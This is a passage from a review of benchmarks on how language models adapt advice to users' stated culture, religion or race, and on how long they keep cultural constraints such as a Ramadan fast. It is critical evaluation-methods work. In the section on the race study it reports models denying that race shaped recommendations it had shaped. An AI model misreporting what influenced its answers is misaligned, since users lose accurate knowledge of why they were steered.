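The researchers compared four prompting conditions. In the first, the model saw only the health question. The second added the earlier conversations, and the third also added an instruction to look for cultural cues step by step. In the fourth, the prompt spelled out the persona's norms and its stance on each. Each cell gives the follow rate, then the avoid rate, in percent.

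| Model | Question only | With conversations | With step-by-step instruction | With norms spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 / 47.3 | 6.5 / 51.7 | 10.3 / 52.5 | 22.2 / 50.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.1 / 38.2 | 4.9 / 45.3 | 10.5 / 46.9 | 26.7 / 39.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.3 / 38.2 | 4.4 / 46.0 | 5.1 / 46.4 | 23.7 / 27.7 |
| Llama 90B | 1.8 / 39.7 | 2.6 / 37.9 | 3.8 / 39.0 | 14.5 / 25.5 |
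| Qwen3.5 397B | 1.4 / 28.6 | 6.2 / 43.7 | 6.4 / 13.6 | 0.9 / 0.9 |

The Qwen results are hard to use because the model reasoned at length and then gave no answer in half of the cases with extra context. It is also unclear which models took part, because the description of the experiment lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet but the results have DeepSeek-R1 in its place.

The printed harmonic means match those calculated from the rates in every condition except the question-only one, where they are too low for all five models. For GPT-5.2, the paper prints 0.036, but the rates give 0.065. So the conversations raised GPT-5.2's score by about three-quarters, whereas the printed figures imply they tripled it.

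#### Whether models have a Western default

Models scored much better on norms the persona avoids than on norms it follows. The researchers attribute this to a "Western default", which makes models look competent when a user rejects a non-Western norm but resist adopting that norm when the user follows it.

The paper is right that the default matters most. GPT-5.2's avoid rate was already 47.3 percent when it was given only the question. Adding the conversations raised that rate by only 4.4 points and the follow rate by 3, so the model adapted slightly in both directions, but nearly all of the gap was there before it had any information about the user. The paper calls the avoid rate a measure of resistance to stereotypes, which is too generous, since a model can't resist stereotyping a user it has no information about. The paper acknowledges much of this when it says that default answers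 contain few cultural markers to begin with.

The evidence that the default is *Western* is weaker. None of the six cultures is Western, so there is no way to check whether models would accommodate Western customs more readily. Answers with no cultural content would produce the same pattern. Some of the listed norms are also common among patients everywhere, such as preferring plain language to medical jargon (on the Māori list) and putting off care until a problem is severe (on the Burmese list).

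"Resistance" also poorly describes the results of the last condition, in which the prompt spelled out the norms. GPT-5.2's follow rate was 19 points higher than with the question alone, but its avoid rate was less than 4 points higher. For DeepSeek-R1 and Llama, the avoid rate fell well below its question-only level. Naming a norm may make a model bring it up even for a user who avoids it. That would be overgeneralisation, but it would look like progress if a test reported only the follow rate.

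The researchers also found that models adapt less to personas who follow more of their culture's norms. They suggest that models treat such users as outliers, but the gap between the two rates is enough to produce the trend. At GPT-5.2's question-only rates, a persona who follows two norms and avoids eight would get an overall score of 39 percent, while one who follows eight and avoids two would get 12 percent, even though the model had no information about either persona.

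#### What the checklist expects

Even when the norms were spelled out, no model satisfied more than 26.7 percent of the recommendations for norms that personas follow. The models may be ignoring plain information about the user. The checklist may also include things that a good answer can leave out.

The second explanation probably accounts for a fair amount. The average Chinese persona follows or avoids about 16 norms, and each one adds an item to the checklist. The Chinese norms include not booking appointments on dates containing a four and being reluctant to donate organs. An answer about a skin complaint doesn't need to mention either. The researchers tried to prevent this by keeping only questions that GPT-5.2 considered relevant to more than 90 percent of the norms, but it is hard to imagine a health question relevant to that many.

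The judge's instructions say to fail an answer on an item if it leaves out the accommodation, and to lean towards failing it when the case is unclear. The answer doesn't have to name the custom, though. In one of the instructions' examples, the patient fasts in Ramadan, and advice to take medicine after the evening meal passes. This is sensible, but a model might give the same advice to anyone, so some answers pass by coincidence.

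The marking is also shaky. Two people who checked 50 answers agreed with each other 74 percent of the time, and GPT-5.2 agreed with one of them 64 percent of the time and with the other 62 percent. A coin toss would agree with either person about half the time, though the researchers consider the marking robust. GPT-5.2 also wrote the conversations and the checklists, and was one of the models under test. Changes between conditions are more informative than the absolute scores because the same checklist and judge apply throughout.

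### Scoring against a person or a group

*CCBENCH* at least scores each answer against the individual's stance. Where the user's religion matters, *LUCid* (Okite, Misra and colleagues, 2026) instead scores answers against what members of that religion usually want. It has 1,936 questions, each with a long history of earlier conversations. One or a few of these conversations hint at something that should change the answer, such as the user's age, location or faith.

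For religion, the judge decides whether an answer fits the "likely norms, values, and sensitivities" of someone of that faith. It receives the question, the answer and the name of the religion, but not the conversations. If a user had said they were Muslim but did not fast, the judge would receive only "Muslim", so it would have no basis for crediting an assistant that took into account that the user does not fast.

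In one example, a user mentions that the children spent the morning practising short surahs (chapters of the Quran). The user later asks what to wear for exercising outdoors with girlfriends in hot weather. Gemini 3 Flash suggests modest sportswear and sports hijabs, and the judge passes the answer because it addresses possible concerns about modesty. One can reasonably infer from the surahs that the family is Muslim, but they are no evidence that the user covers her hair, let alone that her friends do.

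The model avoided overgeneralising here by writing "if you wear a hijab", which offers an option without claiming anything about the user. But the judge's criteria don't distinguish that answer from one that assumes she wears a hijab.

The benchmark's other example is easier to defend. A user who has mentioned the dome of their neighbourhood mosque asks for taco ideas, and the judge fails an answer that includes avocado in beer batter. Assuming the group norm is a useful precaution here, because the user loses almost nothing if the beer is left out, while a Muslim who avoids alcohol couldn't eat the dish with it.

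The table shows how often answers to the religion questions passed. The percentages imply that there were only 91 of these questions.

| Model | Religion named (%) | Only the relevant conversation given (%) | Question only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 66 | 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99 | 58 | 33 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 100 | 53 | 38 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100 | 42 | 16 |

Near-perfect scores in the first column show that the models and the judge make similar assumptions about what religious people want, but not that users would be happy with the answers. Okite and colleagues also had two people check 100 answers from across the benchmark, and the judge agreed closely with them. But these people checked only whether each answer reflected the user's attribute, not whether the attribute justified the answer. This benchmark, too, tests whether models adapt to what a user discloses rather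 than whether they revise an earlier assumption.

The judge is better than the *CCBENCH* checklist in one respect, because it fails an answer for a meaningful conflict and not for an omission. A better rubric would keep this rule and check for conflicts with the individual's own stance. For the guest who eats halal but doesn't fast, it would fail a plan whose only main course is uncertified steak, and pass a plan with halal chicken at six that never mentions Ramadan.

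#### Disagreement within a culture

Group norms are a less safe standard because members of a group can disagree about them. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States about situations where a custom conflicts with a personal preference. For example, a dinner guest in India might want to start eating while the food is hot, although the custom is to wait for the host. Participants said what they would do themselves and what would be socially appropriate. They agreed with each other least when the situation was set in their own country.

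The researchers suggest that people know more about the variety within their own group and rely on a simpler picture of other groups. If so, a judge that applies a religion's "likely norms" may be enforcing an outsider's view of it. The study covers only 63 situations and looks at nationality rather than religion, so it supports this concern but doesn't prove it.

Borah and colleagues name two opposite errors. A model *over-culturalises* when it enforces a general norm and ignores individual variation, for example by moving the dinner for a user who doesn't fast. It *over-personalises* when it treats one person's preference as sufficient and ignores the norms of the people around them, for example by keeping the meal at six because the host doesn't mind, even though another guest is fasting.

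Models sometimes also doubt what users say about themselves. *The Culture Within* (2026) reports that when users correctly described a custom of their own without naming their country, models doubted them in about a third of cases. Naming the country removed the doubt, so the models trusted the group label more than the user's word. They should do the opposite for a statement such as "I don't fast", which concerns only the user.

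### Stereotyping or personalising

The best-known study of how a user's identity affects advice is about race. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) generated about 120,000 requests for recommendations of American universities or of neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago. Some requests stated the user's race, as in "keep in mind, I am Black". Others hinted at it through dialect or by mentioning something associated with a group, and the rest gave no indication of race.

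For each reply, the researchers looked up the percentage of people in each recommended place who shared the user's race, then averaged these percentages. The average rose substantially when the user stated a race other than White. It rose less, but consistently, when the user mentioned something associated with a group, and dialect had little effect.

The researchers then had the user ask whether race had influenced the recommendations. When the user gave no clue about race, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended neighbourhoods that were on average 12.5 percent Black. For Black users, the figure was 36.5 percent when the model answered yes and 17.1 percent when it answered no. The denials were therefore often misleading, although a model may be unable to report what influenced its answer. The user never asked for a new recommendation, so the study doesn't test revision.

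All seven models in that study are from 2024 or earlier, but later work has found the same pattern in other kinds of advice. According to the literature review in *CCBENCH*, *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) found that models guess demographic traits from a user's language and fall back on stereotypes even when the user has stated the traits.

In *CompAIssionate Other*, Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing overgeneralisation from a disclosure. They took about 1,300 social media posts by people in distress, none of which mentioned the writer's identity, and added a sentence such as "I'm Muslim" to the start of each. They also tested majority identities such as Christian, neutral statements such as "I'm a student", and the unchanged posts.

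Six models replied, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The added sentence made little difference to whether they recognised a risk of suicide or pointed to crisis services. But when the person's identity was marginalised, several models more often attributed the distress to hardship related to that identity, though the writers had made no such connection. Many of these replies were otherwise kind, so a judge that scored only warmth or cultural awareness could easily have rewarded them.

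*How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (2026) reports that stating an LGBTQIA+ identity in questions about mental health often led models to assume emotional or social difficulties that the question hadn't mentioned, while stating that the user was straight did not. Disclosing an LGBTQIA+ identity changed the framing of the replies more than the advice.

Religion can also affect how advice is framed. In *When Personalization Becomes Bias*, Khan, Umer and colleagues (2026) used ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to simulate 432 exchanges between financial advisers and clients. By their criteria, only 12 to 18 percent of the replies were free of religious bias, and the advisers often appealed to their own faith when replying to non-religious clients. The prompts stated both people's religion, which invites some religious language, and the researchers didn't test whether religion changed the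 financial recommendations.

### When to adapt to a stated identity

One reason to adapt to a user's identity is that ignoring it isn't neutral. In the study by Kantharuban and colleagues, White users received much the same recommendations whether or not they stated their race, because the default already suited them. Other users had to reveal more to get recommendations that fit equally well, at least by the study's measure. A user's background can also be relevant to the problem they want help with. Discrimination harms mental health, as Goel and colleagues point out, and support that never considers it may miss what is wrong. Someone who mentions their faith while planning a dinner probably also expects it to affect the suggestions.

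The case for caution is that the label gives little information about the individual. A model that acts on it can steer people towards narrower choices. When Black users stated their race, Llama 3.1 70B recommended neighbourhoods that were home to just 7.8 percent of the three cities' Black population. Users may not notice the steering, in which case they can't object to it. *NORMCRAFT* (2026), which trains models to generate cultural norms for use in advice, warns against treating a common practice as an obligation. It recommends letting users contest a norm and decline advice based on it.

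Much of this conflict goes away once the assistant separates what the user has said from what is typical of the group. It should act on the first without hesitation. How it should handle the second depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do. A halal dish does little harm if the guest doesn't need it and is important if they do, so the assistant can add one to the menu without asking. Moving the dinner to sunset would inconvenience the whole team, so the assistant needs evidence that someone is fasting. When someone in distress mentions their religion, a wrong guess about the cause could leave them feeling misunderstood, so the assistant should ask before connecting the two.

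A rubric for the user who is Muslim but doesn't fast could be similar. The reply would pass if it kept the six o'clock start, either offered halal food or asked about it, and made no claims about whether the user drinks or prays. The test would also need a matching conversation in which the user does fast, because an assistant that never changes the start time would pass the first one.

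## Whether the revision lasts

Users rarely stop after one corrected reply. Someone planning the team dinner will go on to ask for an invitation, a drinks order and a timetable, and the assistant could bring back the wine in any of them. Suppose the user mentions the fast in the third message and the assistant withdraws the wine. In the ninth message, the user asks for a short speech for the host, and the assistant writes one that ends "so please raise your glasses of wine". A test that stopped at the third reply would miss this mistake.

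In *CulSTAR*, Zheng, Tan and colleagues (2026) call this *cultural drift*. An assistant drifts when it weakens, replaces or contradicts a cultural constraint that the conversation established and that still applies.

Drift differs from *forgetting*, in which the assistant can't say who is fasting when the user asks. The assistant that wrote the speech might answer that question correctly. Drift also differs from a proper *update*, which the assistant should make when the user changes the facts again. If the dinner moves to the week after Ramadan, it can start at six even if the sun hasn't set, and an assistant that still waited for sunset would be following an outdated constraint. The steak would still be wrong, because the certificate covers only the chicken.

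### Remembering without applying

Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, tried to distinguish forgetting from a failure to apply what the model remembers. They gave seven models a standing instruction, such as answering in exactly three bullet points, and followed it with related requests that didn't repeat it. Whenever a reply broke the instruction, they asked the model, in a copy of the conversation, to restate it. The models failed 79 of 875 tests but could still restate the instruction in 70 of those 79.

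This study is small, and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounts for 47 of the failures. It also contains little evidence of gradual loss, since the models passed 90.9 percent of tests at turn 3 and 90.0 percent at turn 12. Some failures were unrelated to the length of the conversation. When the researchers extended the conversation to 50 turns, every failure on a numerical limit at that point involved counting, so the model may have remembered the limit but miscounted.

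Cultural constraints raise the same difficulty, because an assistant can remember that guests eat halal food without knowing that a sauce contains wine. *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports a close parallel in long Chinese conversations. A user mentions cat hair on the couch, talks about other things for more than 40 turns, and then asks for flowers for the home. In a task of this kind, Grok 4.5 remembered the cat and knew that lilies are poisonous to cats, but recommended other flowers that are also poisonous to them. On the 34 tasks that depend on an early, casual remark, GPT-5.5 did best, with 71 percent of the available credit, while Claude Opus 4.7 earned 52 percent and Grok 4.5 earned 49. The researchers chose tasks that models found hard, so failures in ordinary use are probably less common. The tasks also test whether a model adapts its answer to earlier context,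 rather than whether it revises an assumption.

Storing facts in a separate memory doesn't guarantee that the model will use them. *One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026) checked whether systems could recall 497 facts in one test and apply them in another. Models with the whole history in view recalled a fact but didn't use it in 11 to 16 percent of cases, compared with 21 to 27 percent for systems with a separate memory.

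### When the facts change again

One remedy for drift is to remind the model of the constraint before every reply. Zhu and Yuan found that this recovered 62 percent of the lost compliance. But when the user had changed the instruction and the reminder still gave the old version, models followed the old version in 74.3 percent of cases. Correcting the reminder reduced that to zero. A model whose memory preserves constraints but never updates them would therefore still plan the dinner for after sunset once Ramadan had ended.

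Models adapt fairly well when the user replaces an instruction outright. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested models in 50-turn conversations with instructions about form and style, such as avoiding pronouns. When one instruction applied throughout, accuracy fell by 26 percent on average from the first turn to the last. When the user replaced the instruction every five or ten turns, accuracy returned to its initial level each time, but then often fell faster than it had after the first instruction. If cultural disclosures behave the same way, a test that scores only the next reply will measure the assistant when its accuracy is highest.

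Users don't always announce a change, though. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who cycles to work, later mentions a broken leg, and then needs a commuting plan. Its benchmark tests models on such changes with three kinds of question. Where a change in one fact undermined another, as in this example, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised 69 percent of the time that the old fact no longer held when asked directly. It took the change into account in 55 percent of its practical advice. When the question assumed the old fact was still true, as in a request for a bicycle maintenance plan, it answered satisfactorily only 14 percent of the time. It was the best of the models tested without an added memory system.

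The dinner could change in the same way. A user who writes "Eid was lovely, but the venue can only do the Friday after" implies that the fast is over without mentioning it.

### Cultural anchors

Unlike these experiments, *CultureConverse-Long*, a dataset that Zheng and colleagues built alongside CulSTAR, tests cultural constraints over long conversations. It extends the benchmark by Tan and colleagues from plans of three to five steps to plans of 10 to 20 steps, with conversations of up to 20 turns. It has 500 scenarios, 50 for each of the original benchmark's ten regions. Each model goes through every scenario once in English and once in a language of the region, which makes 1,000 conversations per model. The simulated user reveals the context gradually.

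The researchers took 3,090 *cultural anchors* from the hidden scenario descriptions, an average of about six per scenario. An anchor is one checkable cultural requirement, such as a taboo or a ritual norm, that applies to identified turns of the conversation. In the plan, 60 percent of the anchors come up in at least two steps, and their first and last appearances are 7.7 steps apart on average. The assistant could therefore forget a constraint before it matters again.

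A judge, GPT-5.5, then scores each anchor in two steps:

1. **Does the anchor apply to this turn?** If the scenario already links the anchor to the turn, it applies automatically. Otherwise the judge decides from the anchor, the evidence for it, the user's latest message and whatever earlier dialogue it needs. It doesn't see the assistant's reply.
2. **Does the reply maintain the anchor?** The judge now reads the reply and gives it one of five labels, two of which count as maintaining the anchor and three as violating it.

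The first step hides the reply from the judge so that the assistant can't avoid a penalty by ignoring the constraint. If the judge saw a speech that never mentioned the fast, it might label the fast irrelevant to the speech.

The table gives an invented reply for each label. The anchor is that the fasting guests eat and drink nothing before sunset at 6.10 pm.

| Label | Reply | Result |
|---|---|---|
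| Explicit | "Serve the food at 6.15, once your guests can break their fast." | Maintained |
| Implicit | "Serve the food at 6.30." | Maintained |
| Attenuated | "Try to serve the food fairly late." | Violated |
| Replaced | "Serve fish at five, since people who are fasting avoid meat." | Violated |
| Contradicted | "Put out nuts at 5.30, before sunset." | Violated |

The attenuated label also covers replies that omit a relevant requirement, which makes the test strict. Most violations are of the milder kinds. In the English results in the table below, contradictions make up at most 40 percent of any model's violations.

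### The four measures on a small example

Suppose the dinner conversation has three anchors and ten turns, and the user reveals the fast and the halal certificate in turn 3. A dash means the anchor doesn't apply to that turn.

| Turn | The user needs | No alcohol | Nothing before sunset | Certified meat only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A revised plan | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| 4 | An invitation | – | Kept | – |
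| 5 | A drinks order | Kept | – | – |
| 6 | A serving time | – | Kept | – |
| 7 | A main course | – | – | Kept |
| 8 | Snacks for arriving guests | – | Broken | – |
| 9 | A speech for the host | Broken | – | – |
| 10 | A timetable for the waiters | Kept | Broken | – |

In turn 8 the assistant schedules nuts for 5.30, and in turn 9 it includes wine in the toast. Its timetable in turn 10 changes the wine to juice but keeps the nuts at 5.30.

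The *anchor maintenance rate* is the share of applicable anchor–turn pairs in which the reply keeps the anchor. Here the assistant keeps the anchor in 8 of the 11 applicable pairs, so the rate is 73 percent.

*Survival* measures how long an anchor lasts before its first violation. It counts only the turns to which the anchor applies, so the speech is the third turn for the alcohol anchor, although it is the ninth turn of the conversation. The difficulty is that some anchors run out of turns before anything goes wrong. The meat anchor applies only twice, and nobody knows whether the assistant would have kept it a third time. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard tool in medical research for patients who leave a study early, deals with this by counting each anchor only while it is still under observation:

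$$\hat S(r)=\prod_{j\le r}\left(1-\frac{d_j}{n_j}\right)$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of anchors that have reached their $j$th applicable turn without an earlier violation, and $d_j$ is the number violated for the first time at that turn. All three anchors survive their first two turns. Only the alcohol and sunset anchors reach a third, and the assistant breaks one of them, so

$$\hat S(3)=\left(1-\frac{0}{3}\right)\left(1-\frac{0}{3}\right)\left(1-\frac{1}{2}\right)=0.5$$

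*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the same estimator for the number of steps before an agent ends a task.

The *recovery rate* is the share of violated anchors that the assistant later resumes keeping and still keeps at the last turn where each applies. The assistant violates two anchors, alcohol and sunset, and recovers only on alcohol, so the rate is 50 percent.

The *longest run of violations* is the largest number of applicable turns in a row in which the assistant breaks an anchor. The runs here are 1 for alcohol, 2 for sunset and 0 for meat, with a mean of 1. Together with the recovery rate, this measure helps distinguish a brief lapse from a lasting one.

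### How CulSTAR works

CulSTAR is the researchers' attempt to reduce drift. It adds an explicit memory to an existing model and trains the model to maintain and use it. The memory has separate places for confirmed facts about the user, uncertain inferences, constraints of the situation, open questions, supporting evidence, and cultural information the system has looked up. After each message, the model can change it with five operations:

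| Operation | What it does | Example for the dinner |
|---|---|---|
| Add | Records something new | Several guests are fasting |
| Refine | Makes an entry more precise | Four guests are fasting |
| Reweight | Changes the confidence in an entry | The user is probably fasting too |
| Resolve | Closes an open question | The dinner is in London |
| Deprecate | Marks an entry as no longer valid | The fast no longer applies, because the dinner is after Ramadan |

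Deprecating the old assumption allows a proper update. Keeping guesses apart from confirmed facts should also make overgeneralising less likely, though the researchers don't measure that.

In each turn, the model first decides whether to answer, ask a question or use a tool, such as a web search or a database of 1,268 entries about taboos. It then drafts a reply and a memory update, checks the draft against earlier turns and known taboos, and rewrites it if necessary. The researchers call this rewriting revision, but it changes a draft the user hasn't seen, not advice already given.

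After a short period of supervised training to teach the output format, the researchers used reinforcement learning on 3,166 single turns from short conversations. The model attempted each turn 12 times, and training made it more likely to repeat whatever scored above the average of the 12. A single score for the final reply wouldn't show which step had gone wrong, so each stage has its own reward:

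- The draft earns credit for such things as meeting the user's goal, avoiding taboos, choosing the right tool and updating the memory correctly. To check the memory, the researchers apply the model's update and a reference update to the same starting memory and compare the changes.
- The check earns 45 percent of its credit for deciding correctly whether the draft needs rewriting, and the rest for identifying real problems. Reporting problems of the wrong kind costs points.
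- The rewrite earns credit for its quality and for fixing the problems found. Part of its score depends on whether it improves on the draft, and there a decline counts one and a half times as much as an equal improvement.

Every training turn starts from a correct memory, so the model never has to deal with its own earlier mistakes during training. No reward covers what happens ten turns later. The researchers expected constraints to last if each update was right, and they tested this with memories the model had written.

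### Results

The researchers applied CulSTAR to three models with about 8 billion parameters each. SEA-LION is a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. Each cell gives the English result for the original model, then for the same model with CulSTAR.

| Measure | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | SEA-LION-v4-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance rate (%) | 66.6 → 74.0 | 58.4 → 75.3 | 64.0 → 71.4 |
| Survival through 3 applicable turns (%) | 41.7 → 49.6 | 29.7 → 67.3 | 34.9 → 44.1 |
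| Survival through 5 applicable turns (%) | 30.5 → 42.3 | 21.9 → 53.1 | 25.6 → 35.9 |
| Contradictions (% of applicable pairs) | 13.2 → 6.6 | 12.2 → 7.2 | 10.9 → 10.2 |
| Recovery rate (%) | 55.7 → 56.1 | 46.7 → 62.7 | 49.9 → 59.5 |
| Mean longest run of violations | 2.29 → 1.85 | 2.46 → 1.41 | 2.07 → 1.99 |

The original Llama model kept anchors in more than half of the applicable turns, but only about a fifth of its anchors lasted through five such turns without being broken. An average can look tolerable even when most anchors fail at some point, which is the best argument for also reporting survival.

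CulSTAR improved every measure, and Llama gained the most. In the regional languages, Llama's maintenance rate rose from 50.5 to 76.9 percent and its five-turn survival from 13.6 to 40.6 percent. Qwen's recovery rate rose from 54.4 to 66.1 percent in the regional languages but barely changed in English. Qwen may still have improved at repair in English, because the rate covers only anchors that the model has violated. If CulSTAR prevented the easier violations, the remaining ones would be harder to recover from.

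The memory seems to account for most of the improvement in persistence. For Llama in English, the version with the memory and supervised training but no reinforcement learning gained 28.2 of the 31.2 points in five-turn survival. Reinforcement learning mattered more for contradictions, which fell from 11.2 to 7.2 percent when the researchers added it. Rewarding only the final reply, with the same tools and memory design, gave a slightly higher maintenance rate in English than CulSTAR but left contradictions at 11.1 percent.

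#### Whether the violations are drift

The survival figures probably overstate the drift. The original Llama model violated about 70 percent of its anchors within three applicable turns, but only about 26 percent of the remaining anchors over the next two. With CulSTAR, those rates were 33 and 21 percent, so most of Llama's improvement came early. Qwen's improvement was less concentrated in the early turns. Its violation rate between the third and fifth turns fell from 27 to 15 percent.

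Early violations are ambiguous, partly because some anchors are harder than others and would fail first in any case. An anchor can also fail the first time it applies, which means the assistant never adopted the constraint, so it didn't drift. The anchors come from the hidden scenario, which includes taboos that the simulated user may never state. CulSTAR can look these up and the original models can't, so part of its advantage may be better knowledge rather than better persistence. Testers could separate the two by starting the count only after the assistant has kept an anchor once.

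Errors by the judge also affect survival more than an average, because a single false alarm ends an anchor's survival. The judge, GPT-5.5, found 85 percent of the violations that human annotators had marked, but its other published accuracy figure implies that about four in ten of the violations it reported were false alarms. If the judge marks the next replies correctly after a false alarm, the error also creates a false recovery.

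The results also don't show how well CulSTAR would work with today's strongest models. An 8-billion-parameter model is small, and a larger one may need less help keeping track of a conversation. The scores of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on early remarks suggest that these models could still improve, but those tasks weren't about culture. CulSTAR takes about 1.8 times as long to run as the original model.

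### Fixed anchors and legitimate changes

The researchers write the anchors before the conversation begins and use the same ones for every model. This keeps the comparison fair, but it can penalise an assistant for a correct update. Suppose the scenario links the sunset anchor to turn 9, and in turn 8 the user moves the dinner to the week after Ramadan. The anchor still applies automatically, so an assistant that correctly goes back to six o'clock could lose a point. For turns without such a link, the judge reads the user's latest message and could decide that the anchor no longer applies.

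This may be rare in CultureConverse-Long, because the simulated user follows a plan built around the same constraints. It would matter more with real users, who change their minds. Anchors would be better if they had an end as well as a beginning. The sunset anchor would then expire when the dinner moved, while the meat anchor would stay, and a new check would penalise an assistant that still planned around the fast. Without such a check, the benchmark can't show whether CulSTAR's deprecate operation works.

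### Recovery and revision

Of the four measures, recovery comes closest to measuring revision, because the assistant has to go from breaking a constraint to following it. But it doesn't show why the assistant changed. If the first violation came before the disclosure and the assistant followed the constraint afterwards, the disclosure may well have prompted a revision. If the violation and the recovery both came after the disclosure, as with the wine in the invented conversation, the assistant may have corrected itself, the user may have complained, or the next request may have made the mistake less likely. To attribute a recovery to the disclosure, researchers would need to compare the conversation with a matching one without the disclosure.

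An assistant can also recover without correcting anything it wrote earlier. In the invented conversation, it gets credit for listing juice in the waiters' timetable, but it never corrects the speech, so the host will still ask the fasting guests to raise their glasses of wine.

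## Scoring: controls, rubrics and judges

To show that the user's disclosure led the assistant to correct its plan, testers have to compare the conversation with others that differ from it in a single respect. A final plan that suits the fasting guests isn't enough, because the assistant might have suggested juice and chicken after dark anyway, or it might rewrite any plan whenever the user sounds unhappy.

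### Four versions of one conversation

For the team dinner, four versions are enough. Each ends with the user asking for the complete plan, so testers always have a whole plan to mark.

| Version | Opening message | Message after the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Late disclosure | The request | "Several guests are fasting for Ramadan, and the caterer's halal certificate covers only the chicken." |
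| Early disclosure | The request with the same two facts | "The room looks out on the river." |
| Irrelevant remark | The request | "The room looks out on the river." |
| Empty objection | The request | "I don't think this plan works." |

The early version tests whether the model adapts to context, while the late version tests whether it revises an assumption. The early version includes the remark about the river so that both have the same number of messages. Extra messages can lower accuracy by themselves, as in Intent-Eval, where two innocuous messages lowered it by more than 4 points.

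For the other three versions, testers can copy the conversation just after the first answer and continue each copy differently, so the assistant always starts from the same faulty plan. If the assistant responds to the objection by asking what is wrong, the user should give no details, because any detail would turn the objection into a disclosure.

Testers then ask the same question about every final plan: would it suit the guests described in the disclosure? If $P$ is the percentage of plans that pass, two differences matter most:

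$$\text{gain from disclosure}=P_{\text{late}}-P_{\text{irrelevant}}$$

$$\text{cost of late disclosure}=P_{\text{early}}-P_{\text{late}}$$

The table gives invented results for two assistants.

| | Early (%) | Late (%) | Irrelevant (%) | Objection (%) | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 80 | 62 | 12 | 20 | 62 − 12 = 50 | 80 − 62 = 18 |
| Assistant B | 45 | 43 | 25 | 40 | 43 − 25 = 18 | 45 − 43 = 2 |

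Assistant A makes good use of the disclosure, though it would have done better with the facts at the start. Assistant B's scores in the two versions differ by only 2 points because B fails most of the dinners in both. An assistant that ignored the fast completely could show no difference, so testers should never report the difference alone.

The objection reveals another problem with B, whose plans pass almost as often after a complaint with no information (40 percent) as after the disclosure (43 percent). B probably switches to a blander plan, such as a later start with juice and vegetables, whenever a user seems dissatisfied, and this happens to suit people who are fasting. The late score is higher than the objection score by 42 points for A and by 3 for B.

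Testers should also count how often the assistant changes the plan in the two control versions. Moving the dinner because of a river view is an error, but it would raise the pass rate if the new time happened to fall after sunset.

If testers exclude a conversation because the assistant asked about diets before planning anything, they should also exclude the early version of the same request. Otherwise the two percentages would cover different sets of dinners, and the gap between them might only reflect which dinners were harder.

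Chance could also account for some of A's 18-point loss. With 200 requests per version, the margin of error is about 9 points either way. With 50, it is about 17, so the true loss could be close to zero. Comparing the versions request by request usually narrows the margin. Zheng and colleagues similarly matched conversations by scenario to test whether reinforcement learning improved CulSTAR beyond what its memory had already achieved. They then recalculated the differences on 10,000 random resamples. In English, the likely range for the fall in contradictions was 2.7 to 5.3 points, while the range for the gain in five-turn survival just included zero.

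### Partial controls in existing benchmarks

None of the benchmarks closest to this test includes all four versions. *CCBENCH* has a question-only condition, which is a useful baseline, but no late-disclosure condition.

CultureConverse includes something like an early disclosure. Tan and colleagues generated training conversations in which the assistant received the user's background, the taboos and the success criteria in advance. That is much more help than a user would give, since the criteria amount to the marking scheme. Yet it raised the average quality score by only 0.13 points on a five-point scale, and the share of conversations free of listed taboos and safety faults by 5.5 percentage points. Building a cultural trap into the scenario lowered the quality score by 0.04 to 0.08 points across the 18 models tested. GPT-5 mini, which wrote the guided replies, may already have been inferring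 most of the hidden information. It seems at least as likely that an overall quality score is barely affected by the mistakes that a test of revision has to find.

Researchers could get a rough version of two controls from CultureConverse without changing its design. Before each later message, the simulated user receives one of 40 style instructions. One is to express doubt about the advice, and another is to reveal a detail that complicates it. A fixed rule picks the instruction based on the scenario and the turn, regardless of what the assistant has written. Comparing the assistant's replies after these two instructions would help separate its response to new facts from its response to doubt.

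### Scoring a turn, an episode or a constraint

Even with good controls, testers have to decide whether to score each reply, the whole conversation (which CultureConverse calls an *episode*), or each cultural requirement separately. The choice matters a great deal in the Malaysian wedding episode, where the father wants written terms from a hotel for a morning tea ceremony.

His second message says that he will bring "ritual items" and asks for a clause permitting them. The assistant drafts one that begins "Hotel permits the client to bring and set up" without asking what the items are, though a tea ceremony for a Taoist and Buddhist family may well involve incense, and hotels have rules about open flames. The father has to raise this himself in his next message. Applying a rubric to each turn would give roughly the following results, assuming his complaint is accurate.

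| Turn | What the father writes | What a turn-level rubric records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | He asks what to get in writing | No sign of a fire risk yet, so nothing to score on this point |
| 2 | He will bring ritual items and wants a clause permitting them | Possible conflict missed, with no question about the items |
| 3 | The assistant missed fire safety, and he will bring incense and an altar | Safety addressed, but only after the user named the problem |
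| 4 | Should he walk out or go to the general manager? | Check whether the written terms still cover the incense |

Scoring the third row also requires checking whether the response amends the clause from turn 2. That clause permits the items without conditions, so advice on how to discuss safety with the manager isn't a full revision on its own.

The judge gave the episode 4 for honesty, 4 for harmlessness and 5 for helpfulness. The 5 is defensible because by the end the father has advice on everything he asked about. Failing to identify the conflict between the ritual and the hotel's safety rules is one of the listed failures, but the criterion doesn't cover when the assistant must identify it, or whether doing so still counts after the user has pointed it out. An episode score can therefore measure only how well off the user is at the end.

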